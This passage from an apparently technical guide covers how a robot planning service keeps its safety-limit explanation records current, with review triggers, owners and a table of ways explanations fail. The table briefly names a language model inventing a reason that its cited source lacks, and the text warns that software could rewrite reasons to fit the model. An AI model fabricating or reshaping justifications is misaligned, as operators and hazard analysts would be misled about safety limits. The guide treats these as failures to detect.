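The seven failures also differ in how much harm they can do. If a record is missing, the operator can at least find that out, but an outdated record gives the operator a false reason backed by a genuine document. The auditor should therefore count unanswered questions and wrong answers separately. Somebody has to write the five missing records, while the two outdated ones show that the plant is failing to review the records it has.

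### Keeping records current

A record that was correct when someone wrote it can become wrong without anyone touching it. A plant can manage this with the following procedure:

1. **List the events that trigger a review.** Each event needs someone to report it:

   | Event | Who reports it | What to review |
   |---|---|---|
   | The west exit opens or closes | Control room | Records that depend on the exit |
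   | Technicians replace the charge sensor | Maintenance team | Limits that allow for sensor error |
   | Someone edits the planning model | Version-control software | Records linked to the changed lines |
   | The hazard analysis changes | Lead hazard analyst | Records that cite it |
   | Operators keep requesting the same waiver | Safety manager | The record for that limit |
   | An incident occurs or a review date passes | Safety manager | Records for the rules involved |

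2. **Assign an owner and a deadline.** If neither the record's owner nor the deputy responds in time, the review goes to the safety manager.
3. **Link versions of the model, record and source.** Before giving a reason, the service checks that the record matches the planning model in use and the current hazard analysis. The record needs links to every line it depends on. A link to the line with the 60 alone would miss the heavier camera, which changes only the line for the trip's consumption.
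4. **Withdraw expired reasons immediately.** When the control room reports that the exit is open, the service stops giving the closed exit as the current reason. The limit itself stays in force.
5. **Review the record and the limit together.** The analyst confirms, corrects or retires the record. If the limit changes, the new limit and its record take effect at the same moment.
6. **Explain the change.** Baier and colleagues include consistency among their measures of a good explanation: if the reasons for a decision have changed, the system should explain why its answers differ. An operator who heard "60%" yesterday and hears "45%" today should also hear that the exit has reopened and that the analyst has approved the lower limit.

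None of the six studies of plan explanations tested a procedure like this. It is weak because it depends on someone reporting each event. The monthly audit should therefore include a few records that nobody has asked about, and the auditor should inspect the exit in person instead of relying on its status in the system.

### How explanations go wrong

Some failures show up in a simple check, while others are visible only in what operators do next:

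| What goes wrong | How it shows | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| The answer doesn't match the model | Recomputing it gives a different result | Software team |
| The service mistakes a search that ran out of time for proof that no plan exists | A longer search finds a plan | Software team |
| The language model invents a reason | The cited source doesn't contain it | Software team |
| The reason has expired | A validity condition no longer holds | Record owner |
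| The answer is true but misses the point | The operator rephrases the question or phones someone | Service designer |
| The answer comes too late | The log shows that the operator had already acted | Service designer |
| The operator draws too broad a conclusion | In a teach-back test, the operator dismisses the whole reserve | Trainer |
| A convincing reason supports a wrong plan | Operators accept more wrong plans with explanations than without | Safety manager |
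| The reason exposes an error in the model | The reason and the model imply different rules | Lead hazard analyst |

An explanation is useful when it exposes an error in the model. The easiest case to spot is the mistyped limit of 40, which the record lists as 60. The robot should use 60 until the analyst establishes which figure is wrong, since the error could be in the record instead.

An omission, such as the lack of an escape reserve for tank A, is harder to find by comparing files. The explanation for tank B is accurate and its record agrees with the model, so every automatic check passes. The omission may go unnoticed until an operator hears the reason for tank B's limit and asks why it doesn't apply to tank A.

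The lead hazard analyst should decide whether tank A needs a reserve and how large. The safety manager decides whether the robot may keep working in the meantime, and the model builder changes the planning model only after the analyst has approved the new limit. The explanation software should report the conflict between the reason and the planning model but not be able to resolve it, because the quickest way to make them agree would be to rewrite the reason to fit the model.
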